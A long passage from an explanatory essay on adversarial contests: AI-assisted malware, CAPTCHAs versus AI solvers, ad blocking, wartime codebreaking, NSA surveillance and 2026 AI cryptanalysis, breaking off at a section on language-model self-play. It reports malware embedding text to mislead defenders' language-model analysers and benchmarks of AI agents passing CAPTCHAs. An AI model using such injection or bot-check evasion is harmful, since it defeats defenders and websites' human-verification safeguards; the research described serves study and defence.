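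Researchers have built more capable malware in the laboratory than anyone has reported in these cases. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, describes a prototype that learns as it spreads and moves between devices without human guidance. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that experts disagree about how alarming this is. Other AI systems have carried out whole intrusions, but those are better evidence about the models than about malware.

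It is uncertain how common such malware is. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on customers' computers, where the company's existing methods detected them all. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached. Sample counts can therefore exaggerate the threat, but the customer data ended in June 2025, before most of the cases described here became public. Unit 42 also does not describe any of the 12 as calling a language model while running, so its finding that AI "does not evade detection" applies mainly to malware that people wrote with AI's help. The company has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells the detector.

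Recorded Future likewise found that attackers in the first half of 2026 mostly used AI to improve existing malware and methods. The break-in SC Media describes fits this pattern. The intruder used an AI-written script to map the victim's network, and no signature existed for the script because it was unique. Attackers can now use a new program for each victim, which makes signatures less useful, but defenders can still monitor what the program does.

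Some defenders now use language models to examine suspicious files, and attackers have begun to put text in malware to mislead these models. Markovic reports that Cisco's researchers traced one such passage to an instructor in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The same trick appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

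## CAPTCHAs and ad blocking

The contest over CAPTCHAs was started partly to improve AI, unlike those over spam, fraud and malware. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as typing out a distorted word, that a website sets before it lets a visitor open an account or post a comment. The website uses it to detect automated programs, or bots, which evade detection by passing as people.

### A contest designed to advance AI

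In September 2000 Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University that bots were advertising in Yahoo's chat rooms and opening hundreds of free email accounts to send spam. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) set out the theory behind the university's answer in *CAPTCHA*. They needed a test that a program could generate and grade, and that most people could pass but current programs could not. Everything about it was public except the random choices behind each puzzle, so an attacker could not pass the test by stealing a list of answers. Either the test would hold, and websites could tell people from programs, or someone would break it and solve a useful problem in AI. The researchers expected this to induce even "otherwise malicious programmers" to advance the field, much as codes based on factoring had advanced computational number theory. Von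 Ahn wanted people to break the tests "because we want people to do good AI", according to Robinson (2002), in *Up to the Challenge*.

Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with probability greater than η can be turned into a solution to a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is hard to find. The gap between the pass rates of people and programs can start small, because repeating the test widens it. If people solve 90% of puzzles and the best program solves 30%, a site that requires at least four correct answers out of five will admit 92% of people and only 3% of the program's attempts, but everyone has to work through five puzzles instead of one.

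The argument holds only if breaking the test solves a more general problem than the test itself. For distorted words, the proof is almost a matter of definition, since a program that can read words under a given kind of distortion has solved the problem of reading words distorted that way. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that there was no proof linking Yahoo's test to reading in general, and urged attackers to look for methods that would generalise. The argument also requires that attackers use programs and that beating the test is worth the cost of research.

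### Where the winning methods came from

Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. The method in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) identified the word 92% of the time. It also passed 33% of the time on a harder version that asked for three of ten overlapping words. The method describes each point on an outline by where the other points lie relative to it, then looks for a known shape with a similar description. Malik and a former student had developed it the year before to recognise objects of any kind. Blum told Robinson that he was delighted, particularly because the method was so general.

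Mori and Malik wrote on their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that dealing with the puzzles' deliberate clutter had helped them understand object recognition. Moy and colleagues (2004) used a more specialised attack, which solved the puzzles more accurately than Mori and Malik's. In *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, they estimated how each image had been distorted and read 99% of EZ-Gimpy words.

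Distorted text lost most of its value as a test in 2013. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) at Google describe a neural network that transcribed the hardest words in the company's reCAPTCHA service with 99.8% accuracy. They had designed the network to read house numbers for Google's maps, and it helped the company extract close to 100 million street numbers. For reCAPTCHA, they changed the sizes of some layers and trained the network on millions of puzzle images.

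reCAPTCHA then moved to grids of photographs, in which visitors select every square that shows, say, a bus. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, passed 100% of their test sessions, where earlier attacks had solved 68% to 71%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Plesner's bot could fail many puzzles in a session and still pass in the end. It used YOLO, a family of general object detectors, which the researchers tuned on about 14,000 labelled images for one kind of grid and used without further training for another. With a real user's browsing history, the bot needed an average of 2.7 puzzles per session, against 3.5 for a human volunteer. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was only one volunteer.

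Specialised training has since become less necessary. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent on a general model that could interpret images and text. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types with no training on CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a collection of interactive puzzles, still found the best agents far below human level. By February 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reported that the protection offered by many current systems had "effectively collapsed".

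In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%) using an ordinary laptop and two free vision models, neither trained on CAPTCHAs. On a stricter test of single puzzles, the models got only 58% of one type and 43.5% of the other completely right. The pass rate was higher in live sessions partly because reCAPTCHA accepts some imperfect answers and lets visitors try again. A program that solves 43.5% of puzzles has a 94% chance of solving at least one in five, if its attempts are independent. If it had to solve at least four of the five, it would pass only 12% of the time. Repetition strengthens a test only if the site counts failures, but counting them strictly also turns away people who make small mistakes, such as misjudging the edge of a bus.

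Not all solvers rely entirely on borrowed methods. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) describes agents trained on puzzles generated to train them. *VIPER Strike* (2026) presents a solver built for visual-reasoning puzzles, but its accuracy stays above 90% with any of several general language models inside it, so much of its ability still comes from those models.

The record supports half of the 2003 argument. Most of these puzzles were solved with methods that were useful elsewhere, but most of those methods already existed, and the puzzles served to demonstrate them. The defenders may have done more for AI than the attackers. For years reCAPTCHA showed two words, one with a known answer and one that text-recognition software had found difficult, so people who passed the test were also transcribing words for Google. Plesner and colleagues mention that many people suspect the photograph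 grids supplied training data for self-driving cars in the same way.

### Paying people instead

The plan did not account for a cheaper way to get past CAPTCHAs, which was to pay people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found services that would solve 1,000 puzzles for as little as $1, down from about $10 in 2006. A customer's software sent each image to the service, and a worker typed the answer.

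"Re: CAPTCHAs" estimates when a program would become cheaper than human solvers. If the program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of puzzles, and workers earn 50 cents per 1,000 solved, it pays for itself only after about 20 million correct answers, or more than 65 million attempts. It was unlikely to keep working that long. A solver for reCAPTCHA became public in December 2009, and by late January reCAPTCHA had changed its images. The owner of one solving business had tried automation and called it "a big waste of time".

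Motoyama and colleagues concluded that defenders had largely won the contest against CAPTCHA-solving software. In most computer security, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has to recognise them, but with CAPTCHAs the website produced the variants. Criminals who wanted accounts could also buy answers cheaply from human workers, so the people with the strongest motive to break the tests had little reason to research better AI.

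General vision models remove the defender's advantage because a solver that can look for any named object doesn't need rewriting when the site replaces buses with tractors. But they have not always been cheaper than people. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also tested a commercial AI assistant, which cost an average of 15 cents for one type of puzzle and 27 cents for the other, compared with a tenth of a cent for a human answer in 2010. The free models cost almost nothing to run. Solving services have begun to combine models with human workers, according to *COGNITION* (2025).

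### From the puzzle to the visitor's device

Websites responded by relying less on visitors' ability to solve visual puzzles and more on information about the visitors. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2013 that reCAPTCHA already used text as only one of several cues. A later version shows no puzzle and scores each visitor's behaviour from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (probably human). Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the visitor's browser and gives it a cryptographic task. Plesner and colleagues found that their bot had to solve an average of 8.4 puzzles per session without a browsing history, compared with 2.7 with one, although its image recognition was equally good in both cases.

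Another test checks how the visitor reaches the answer. In *HLL*, a set of simulated CAPTCHAs, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) first graded agents only on their final answers. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% over ten types of puzzle. On eight of those types, they then also required clicks and drags consistent with solving the puzzle properly:

| Agent | Answer only | Answer and actions |
|---|---|---|
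| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

The results show a weakness in agents from early 2026, but it is probably temporary because companies are training agents to operate computers for ordinary work. Automated browsers can also fake human behaviour, using free tools that United Nations University describes.

Device attestation is harder to imitate. The visitor's device uses a key held in protected hardware to sign a statement about itself, for example that it is a genuine phone running approved software. A bot on a server has no such key, so better vision does not help it. In April 2026 Google announced Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA, which can ask a suspicious visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play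 Services to do this. CyberInsider relays the objection that access to websites would then depend on devices and software that Google or Apple approves.

Attestation shows that a phone is present, which is imperfect evidence of a person. An attacker can buy phones, or pay people to scan codes as attackers once paid them to read words. But each phone costs money and the system can detect one that scans too often, so the main obstacle becomes expense instead of skill. The change is also incomplete, because Google calls phone verification experimental and still offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't use it. A bot that can solve those puzzles can therefore choose them instead.

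### Filter lists and hidden blockers

An ad blocker is usually a browser extension that tries to identify and remove advertisements, while advertisers and publishers try to get them past it. Most blockers use filter lists, which volunteers maintain. One kind of rule blocks every request to a given address, such as ads.example.com. Another hides parts of a page whose code contains names such as "ad-banner". These rules have the same weakness as antivirus signatures, because a publisher can evade them by changing the address or the name.

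Publishers also began to detect ad blockers. A script on the page adds a decoy with a name that filter lists block, then checks whether the decoy is still there. If it is gone, the site may withhold the article until the reader turns the blocker off. Volunteers responded with more filter lists that target the detection scripts.

Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian (2017), in *The Ad Wars*, tested those lists on archived copies of the 5,000 most popular websites over five years. The lists' coverage grew considerably from 2014, and they eventually matched detection scripts on about 9% of the sites. The true share was probably higher, because a list matches only scripts that fit a rule somebody has written. Part of the rise may have come from more sites using the scripts, so it does not show how much the lists improved. To speed up rule-writing, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise such scripts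 from their code.

In *The Future of Ad Blocking*, Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017) argued that ad blockers could win their arms race with publishers, contrary to the common view that it would go on forever. A browser gives extensions more power than it gives the scripts on a page, so a blocker can show those scripts a page that looks untouched. The technique comes from rootkits, malware that hides by controlling what other programs can see. Regulations and industry rules also require advertisements to be recognisable to people, so a blocker can look for the same signs a reader would, such as the word "Sponsored". Publishers can't remove those signs without breaking the rules, much as spammers can't hide the sales pitch from the customer. The team built prototypes that blocked advertisements and escaped detection.

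### Blocking by appearance

A blocker that detects ads by their appearance on the finished page is unaffected by changes to the underlying code, but it can make mistakes that no reader would make. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) attacked seven ad detectors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Their changes to advertisements, disclosure logos and ordinary page content misled the detectors every time. In one attack, a Facebook user could post an altered picture that made the blocker remove somebody else's post.

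The blocker is hard to defend. It runs on the reader's computer, so publishers can obtain a copy and test changes against it in private, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. It also has to decide almost instantly what to block, without removing legitimate content. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that visual blocking would probably start a new arms race that favoured publishers. The law requires advertisements to be recognisable to readers, but this doesn't guarantee that software can recognise them.

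Both sides of this contest drew mostly on existing work in computer vision. One of the seven detectors used YOLO, which Plesner and colleagues later used against reCAPTCHA, and adversarial examples came from general research on neural networks.

### Control of the browser and the server

Storey's rootkit technique works only while the browser gives extensions enough power, and the browser's maker can change that. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Under Manifest V2, Chrome's old extension system, a blocker could use its own code to inspect each request and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. The new system limits the number of rules and bans code downloaded from outside the extension. Google cited privacy, security and speed as reasons for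 the change. Chrome began disabling the older extensions in 2024 and ended support for them in 2025, while Firefox continued to allow the older method.

So far, the restrictions have had little measured effect on blocking. Lukic and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Privacy vs. Profit*, compared old and new versions of several blockers and found no statistically significant loss in their ability to stop advertisements or tracking. The result doesn't show whether blockers can still respond as fast when a publisher tries something new, which is where the restrictions seem most likely to matter.

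Publishers can also use server-side insertion, in which their server joins the advertisement to the video before sending it. Both arrive in one stream from one address, so the extension has no separate request to block. YouTube began testing this in 2024. A blocker then has to recognise the advertisement inside the stream or find its start and end times. Finding the times may remain possible, because the video player needs them to show a link or a countdown.

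As of 2026, ad blockers still work, but Google, which sells advertising, decides what they can do in Chrome. CAPTCHA puzzles remain mainly as a fallback for visitors whom other checks have not cleared. In both contests, the side that controls the platform can gain ground without getting better at recognition, which also reduces the reward for anyone else who does get better. Like the pressure on spammers' banks, this control can slow a contest by making something scarce, here approved devices or permission to modify a page.

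In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a plan that could have affected both contests by letting websites ask for proof that a visitor's browser and device were genuine. Critics feared that sites would use it to turn away people with ad blockers or unapproved browsers, and Google dropped the plan that year. Kushnir (2026), writing for a company that sells a rival CAPTCHA, sees the QR check as a return of that plan. The check is narrower, since it appears only when a site flags a visitor as suspicious, and the visitor can still solve a puzzle instead. But it also lets the makers of phones and operating systems decide which devices count as genuine.

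## Codebreaking and signals intelligence

In a contest over ciphers, the sender encrypts a message and the codebreaker tries to identify the key, the cipher setting that makes the message readable again. Neither side controls the other's equipment the way Google controls Chrome. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park ended the Second World War with new statistical methods and one of the first electronic computers, which makes codebreaking the strongest historical example of a secret contest producing general ability.

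### Enigma and the Bombe

The German Enigma machine sent each typed letter through rotating wheels, called rotors, that changed the substitution at every keystroke, and through a plugboard that swapped letters in pairs. Marian Rejewski of Poland's Cipher Bureau worked out its wiring in 1932, helped by a German rule that operators send each message's starting position twice. The German services later tightened their practice step by step, both with Enigma and with the Lorenz machine, which enciphered teleprinter messages between senior commanders:

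| Date | German change | What the codebreakers did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1938 | Enigma operators choose their own initial setting | Poles build a searching machine, the bomba, and sets of perforated sheets |
| December 1938 | Two extra rotors, giving 60 possible orders instead of 6 | Poles run short of machines and in July 1939 share their work with Britain and France |
| May 1940 | Army and air force stop sending the starting position twice | Bletchley Park exploits careless operators, then relies on the Bombe |
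| February 1942 | Atlantic U-boats add a fourth rotor | Ten months with almost no success, until captured codebooks help; faster Bombes in 1943 |
| October 1942 | Lorenz operators stop transmitting their wheel settings | A statistical method, which Colossus carries out from 1944 |
| August 1944 | All Lorenz wheel patterns change daily | More Colossus machines, already on order |

The mathematician Alan Turing designed the British Bombe in 1939 to work without the repeated starting position, which he expected the Germans to drop. It needed a crib, a stretch of text that the codebreakers guessed was in the message, such as WETTERVORHERSAGE ("weather forecast"). Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so a placement was wrong if any letter of the crib fell on the same letter in the ciphertext. With 16 letters, this excludes 47% of wrong placements, or 1 − (25/26)¹⁶. The machine then tested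 the rotors:

1. Take one rotor order and one starting position.
2. Assume that the plugboard swaps one letter of the crib, say E, with A.
3. Follow the consequences. The rotor wiring at each place in the crib fixes the plugboard partner of another letter, which fixes the next.
4. If the chain returns to E with a partner other than A, the assumption was false. If every possible partner for E fails in this way, reject the rotor position and try the next.

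The Enigma's three rotors had 17,576 positions and 60 possible orders, which gave about 1.05 million combinations to test. A plugboard with ten cables has about 150 trillion arrangements, but the Bombe didn't have to try them one by one, because its circuits traced all the consequences of an assumed plugboard connection at once. Gordon Welchman added a circuit that exposed many more contradictions by using the plugboard's symmetry: if it turns E into A, it also turns A into E.

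The Germans changed their procedure in May 1940, and bombes with Welchman's circuit did not arrive until August. In the meantime, Bletchley Park depended on an idea of John Herivel's. He had guessed that tired operators would begin the day with the rotors close to the positions they were in when loaded, a habit that gave away part of the key.

### Scoring evidence in decibans

Naval Enigma used three of eight rotors, in 336 possible orders, which were too many to test with the few Bombes available in 1941. Turing devised a way to rule out most of these orders by hand, using pairs of messages enciphered at overlapping machine positions. When clerks lined up such a pair correctly, the two messages had the same letter in the same place about once in 17 letters, compared with about once in 26 when the alignment was wrong, because German uses some letters much more than others.

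To combine such clues, Turing measured evidence in decibans. A piece of evidence is worth one deciban if it multiplies the odds of a theory by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. *Sulla decifratura di Enigma* (2020) explains that Bletchley Park scored each alignment by the logarithm of this factor. With the rates above, a match adds 10 log₁₀(26/17), or 1.85 decibans, and a mismatch subtracts 0.09. If two messages overlap by 100 letters and match in ten places, the matches add 18.5 decibans and the 90 mismatches subtract 8.4. The total of 10.1 multiplies the alignment's odds by about ten, so odds of 1 to 100 become roughly 1 to 10.

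A naive Bayes spam filter does the same calculation by multiplying ratios, but adding is easier for clerks. Both methods treat pieces of evidence as independent, although neighbouring letters are not, and neither are words in an email. The codebreakers therefore gave extra credit for several matches in a row. Turing's wartime paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015 edition), illustrates the deciban with a possible death from heart failure. The man's death in bed adds 4.3 decibans, his father's death from the same cause adds 3.8, and his ground-floor bedroom adds 10, for a total of 18.1.

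### Colossus

The Lorenz machine turned each character into five on-or-off signals and added a stream of key signals to them, so that adding the same key again restored the message. In August 1941 a German operator sent almost the same long message twice with the same key. John Tiltman worked out both texts and recovered the key, and by January 1942 Bill Tutte had used it to deduce the machine's structure, although nobody at Bletchley Park had seen a Lorenz machine.

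Until October 1942, operators announced their wheel settings at the start of each message, which helped the codebreakers find messages with the same key. Then the operators began sending a number from a secret list instead. In November Tutte found a statistical method that needed neither announced settings nor repeated keys. It used the changes in two of the five signals from one character to the next. With the right setting of two wheels, these changes agreed with the ciphertext about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for a wrong setting.

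The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, or 1,271 combinations. For a message of 4,000 characters, the right combination gives about 2,200 agreements and a wrong one about 2,000, with a typical chance variation of 32, so the right one stands out. But testing every combination takes about five million comparisons. The first machine for this job, Heath Robinson, had to keep two fast paper tapes in step. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer, replaced one tape with electronic circuits in Colossus, which had about 1,600 valves and read 5,000 characters a second. At that speed, testing all the combinations one at a time would take 17 minutes. Colossus did its first real work in February 1944.

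Colossus was programmable only in a limited sense. Its operators could change the calculation with switches and plugs, but they could not store a program in it.

### Money, talent and German changes

Wartime budgets and unusual talent could account for much of this. Bletchley Park employed nearly 10,000 people by early 1945, including some of Britain's best mathematicians. Projects without an adapting opponent also made comparable advances. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer larger and more flexible than Colossus, to calculate artillery tables. At Columbia University, Abraham Wald developed a method for inspecting munitions that resembled Turing's codebreaking method. In both, the tester adds up evidence and stops once the total is decisive.

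The best evidence that German changes mattered is their timing. Bletchley Park had much the same staff and money in November 1942 as in September, but in between a German change closed off an important way into Lorenz, and Tutte then found another. That single episode could be a coincidence, and the loss of the U-boat messages in 1942 fits the pattern less well, because the recovery began with codebooks that British sailors took from a sinking submarine rather than with a better method.

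The Germans also tightened their cipher procedures largely as a precaution, rather than in response to Bletchley Park. They suspected leaks more than once, but their investigators concluded that the ciphers were sound. The replayed parasites in Avida likewise kept changing, but not in response to the hosts they faced. The British tried to keep the Germans from discovering the codebreaking. For example, they might send a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they already knew about, to give the Germans another explanation for the attack.

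Gradual change probably helped the codebreakers, as it helped phage lambda evolve to use a second receptor protein. If the Germans had followed strict operating rules, the Allies could not have read Enigma with its plugboard at the time. But the Poles began with a weaker version, and what they learned helped Britain with the stronger ones. Bletchley Park probably achieved as much as it did because of its money and talent, but it needed faster machines and better statistics to keep up with the German changes.

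### Good–Turing and Baum–Welch

Turing also had to estimate how often operators would choose code groups that had not yet turned up in any captured or decoded message. His solution was to look at the groups seen exactly once. If 60 of 1,000 observed groups occurred only once, the chance that the next is a new one is about 60 in 1,000, or 6%. More generally, if nᵣ different items have each appeared r times, an item seen r times should count as though it had appeared

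r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ ÷ nᵣ

times. If 60 groups appeared once and 21 appeared twice, each group seen once counts as 2 × 21 ÷ 60 = 0.7 appearances, which leaves some probability for the unseen groups. Turing's assistant I. J. Good published the method in 1953 as a way to estimate the number of animal species, crediting Turing but not mentioning codes. It later became a standard tool in speech recognition, because even a huge collection of text lacks most possible sequences of words.

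The Baum–Welch algorithm came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Princeton, whose communications research division worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and interception service. It fits a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a sequence of observations comes from a system moving between states that nobody can see. In speech, the observations are sounds and the states can be parts of words. The algorithm starts from a guess, often a random one, and repeats three steps:

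1. Calculate the probability of each state at each moment, given the whole sequence. This combines a pass forward through the data with a pass backward.
2. Add up these probabilities to estimate how often the system moved from each state to each other state, and how often each state produced each observation.
3. Use these estimated frequencies as the new model.

With exact arithmetic, no round makes the observed data less likely. The passes also avoid checking every possible path. With 1,000 observations and two states, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, but each pass takes only about 4,000 steps. Given only English text and two states, the method tends to separate vowels from consonants.

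Jack Ferguson, a colleague of the inventors, gives a first-hand account in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). Lloyd Welch devised the algorithm in 1963 for "a particular problem" that Ferguson does not name. Leonard Baum, Ferguson and others then applied it to a different problem, and Baum spent a couple of years looking for a proof that it always improved the model. Jack Eagon, a visiting mathematician, found one. The Russian engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had already described the forward and backward passes, but only for models with known parameters.

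Government censors had to approve each publication, and Ferguson says that much of the later work never came out. But Baum's papers were published in the late 1960s. Rabiner, in *The Hidden Markov Model*, traces the theory to those papers and dates speech recognition's switch to statistical methods to the late 1970s and early 1980s, so the mathematics may account for as much of the delay as secrecy does. The IEEE Information Theory Society lists cryptanalysis among the algorithm's uses. The algorithm was therefore probably funded for codebreaking and used in it, but no public record shows that an opponent's change of cipher prompted it.

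### What secrecy delayed

For several other results, people outside had reached the same idea before the secret work became public:

| Result | Secret work | Secret work made public | Open counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up weights of evidence | About 1941 | Outline in 1950; Turing's paper in 2012 | Wald, 1945 |
| Good–Turing estimation | About 1941 | 1953 | None before 1953 |
| Colossus | 1943–44 | Photographs in 1975; technical report in 2000 | ENIAC, 1946 |
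| Baum–Welch algorithm | 1963 | Late 1960s | Stratonovich, for part of it |
| Public-key encryption, which needs no shared secret | Britain, 1970–74 | 1997 | United States, 1976–77 |
| Differential cryptanalysis, which traces how changes in a message affect the ciphertext | IBM, 1974, known to the NSA | 1994 | Israel, 1990 |

Codebreakers were often years ahead of open researchers, but their secret work usually contributed little to open research. Good–Turing and Baum–Welch, the methods with the clearest outside influence, are the two that their inventors' colleagues managed to publish. People also took some knowledge with them when they left. Max Newman, who ran the Colossus section, started Manchester University's computer project after the war, although the project's crucial memory device came from radar research.

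In the United States, codebreakers also influenced computing as customers. Former Navy codebreakers founded Engineering Research Associates in 1946, and in 1950 the company delivered Atlas, one of the first American stored-program computers, to the Navy. It then sold a commercial version, the ERA 1101. The NSA, founded in 1952, paid for research into faster circuits from 1957, and in 1962 it received Harvest, the only machine of its kind, which IBM had built to search large volumes of text. Harvest was attached to a main computer, Stretch, that IBM had designed largely for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, so codebreakers were important early customers but not the only ones able to pay for unusual machines.

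An evader can also win outright. A one-time pad encrypts each message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every readable text of that length is then equally consistent with the ciphertext, so faster computers don't help. In October 1948, the Soviet Union changed its main ciphers after a spy told it what American codebreakers could read, and the Americans lost access to nearly all of that traffic.

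### What legislators knew

That loss shows that codebreakers have good reason for secrecy, since an opponent who learns of a success can undo it. But secrecy also covered activities that needed it much less. President Truman created the NSA by a classified order, and a 1959 law let it withhold information about its organisation, staff and activities. Only a few members of Congress received briefings.

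In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and exposed Project SHAMROCK. Since 1945, three telegraph companies had been giving copies of international telegrams to the NSA and its predecessors, which at first mainly wanted foreign governments' enciphered messages. In the 1960s companies began to supply magnetic tapes, which computers could search for names. By the project's final years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. No court had approved the project, and the committee found no evidence that any president after Truman knew of it.

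A separate NSA watch list covered about 1,200 Americans between 1967 and 1973. Documents released in 2013 showed that it had included Church himself.

SHAMROCK grew partly because computers made telegrams easier to sort, but most Americans' telegrams were in plain language, so reading them required no codebreaking. Oversight was poor, as the arms-race claim predicts, but secrecy and the companies' cooperation explain this better than pressure from an opponent's ciphers does.

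Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Act regulates whose messages the government may collect but does not limit how good it may become at breaking ciphers or computers.

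### EternalBlue

As more communications moved onto computers, the NSA also broke into the machines themselves. According to former officials, it used an exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years. EternalBlue used a flaw in Windows file sharing to run an attacker's code on another computer without the user doing anything. After the NSA learned that it might have been stolen, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

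On 12 May the ransomware worm WannaCry used the stolen exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. A patch had been available for 59 days, so slow updating was to blame as well as the theft. But because software can be copied, the attackers did not need the skill to find the flaw or write the exploit. A Bombe was harder to pass on, since it weighed about a ton and needed trained staff.

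The NSA's long silence about the flaw also became a standard example in arguments over when governments should disclose the flaws they find.

### AI codebreaking in 2026

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for standardisation by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

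The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mainly gave advice on managing the project. The same model made the best attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES 200 to 800 times faster. The model found that attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct.

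HAWK did not change while the model worked on it, and nothing in the account suggests that the model acquired its skill by competing with cipher designers. A joint statement by the NSA and two other US agencies links such results to the latest models' ability to solve previously unsolved problems in mathematics.

On 30 November, Anthropic published further results on the lattice methods behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards for encryption and signatures that are meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack in which the number of steps grows much more slowly than expected as n, one dimension of the lattice, increases. As a simplified illustration, an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2⁶⁴ at n = 256, 2⁸¹ at 512 and 2¹⁰⁰ at 1,024. An attack that takes 2^(n/4) steps needs 2⁶⁴, 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ at the same values of n.

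CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) presents the views of a panel of outside cryptographers. The post-quantum standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by other means, so the faster growth does not apply to them directly. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, so the new attack is much less practical than older ones that are already impractical. The panel expected the attack to improve, recommended that the move to the new standards continue, and asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks as well as which had not. NIST (2026) issued its own statement on 3 December and, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

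The day before, US officials had announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* for The Record. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new, valid and separate from the lattice research, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

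In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery and did not name the affected systems.

Open publication let others quickly check and act on the HAWK result. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication, having confirmed the attack (The Hacker News, 2026). Outsiders had to guess at the undisclosed weaknesses. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the NSA's new advice with its old advice and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no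 ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing an attack on it put no users at risk. Publishing a method for breaking a cipher already in use could help attackers before users replace the cipher, which is a good reason to withhold the method for a time. The case for withholding the cipher's name is weaker, because users need the name to decide what to replace first, though it would also tell attackers where to look. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how far ahead the government is. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses.

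Keeping the methods secret may not delay rivals for long. The two companies found weaknesses independently, much as American academics reinvented public-key encryption within a few years of its secret British discovery. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI had become good at codebreaking at an ideal time, while the world was still choosing its next generation of ciphers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

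The NSA is considering proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive AI codebreaking research, limit what commercial users can do and let the agency see significant findings first, Reuters reported on 6 December (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Anthropic's pause began in October, although it published the lattice papers in November. If the proposals take effect, independent panels like the one that assessed those papers may see important results only after the NSA has decided what to do with them.

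## Language models trained to attack and defend each other

Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models against opponents that respond to them, unlike the ciphers that Anthropic's model attacked. This training uses a version of the self-play loop from games. The rules of Go define every legal move and determine the winner, but a language model that practises on questions has no such rules, so its training needs a source of new questions and a reliable way to mark the answers.

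### A proposer, a solver and a checker

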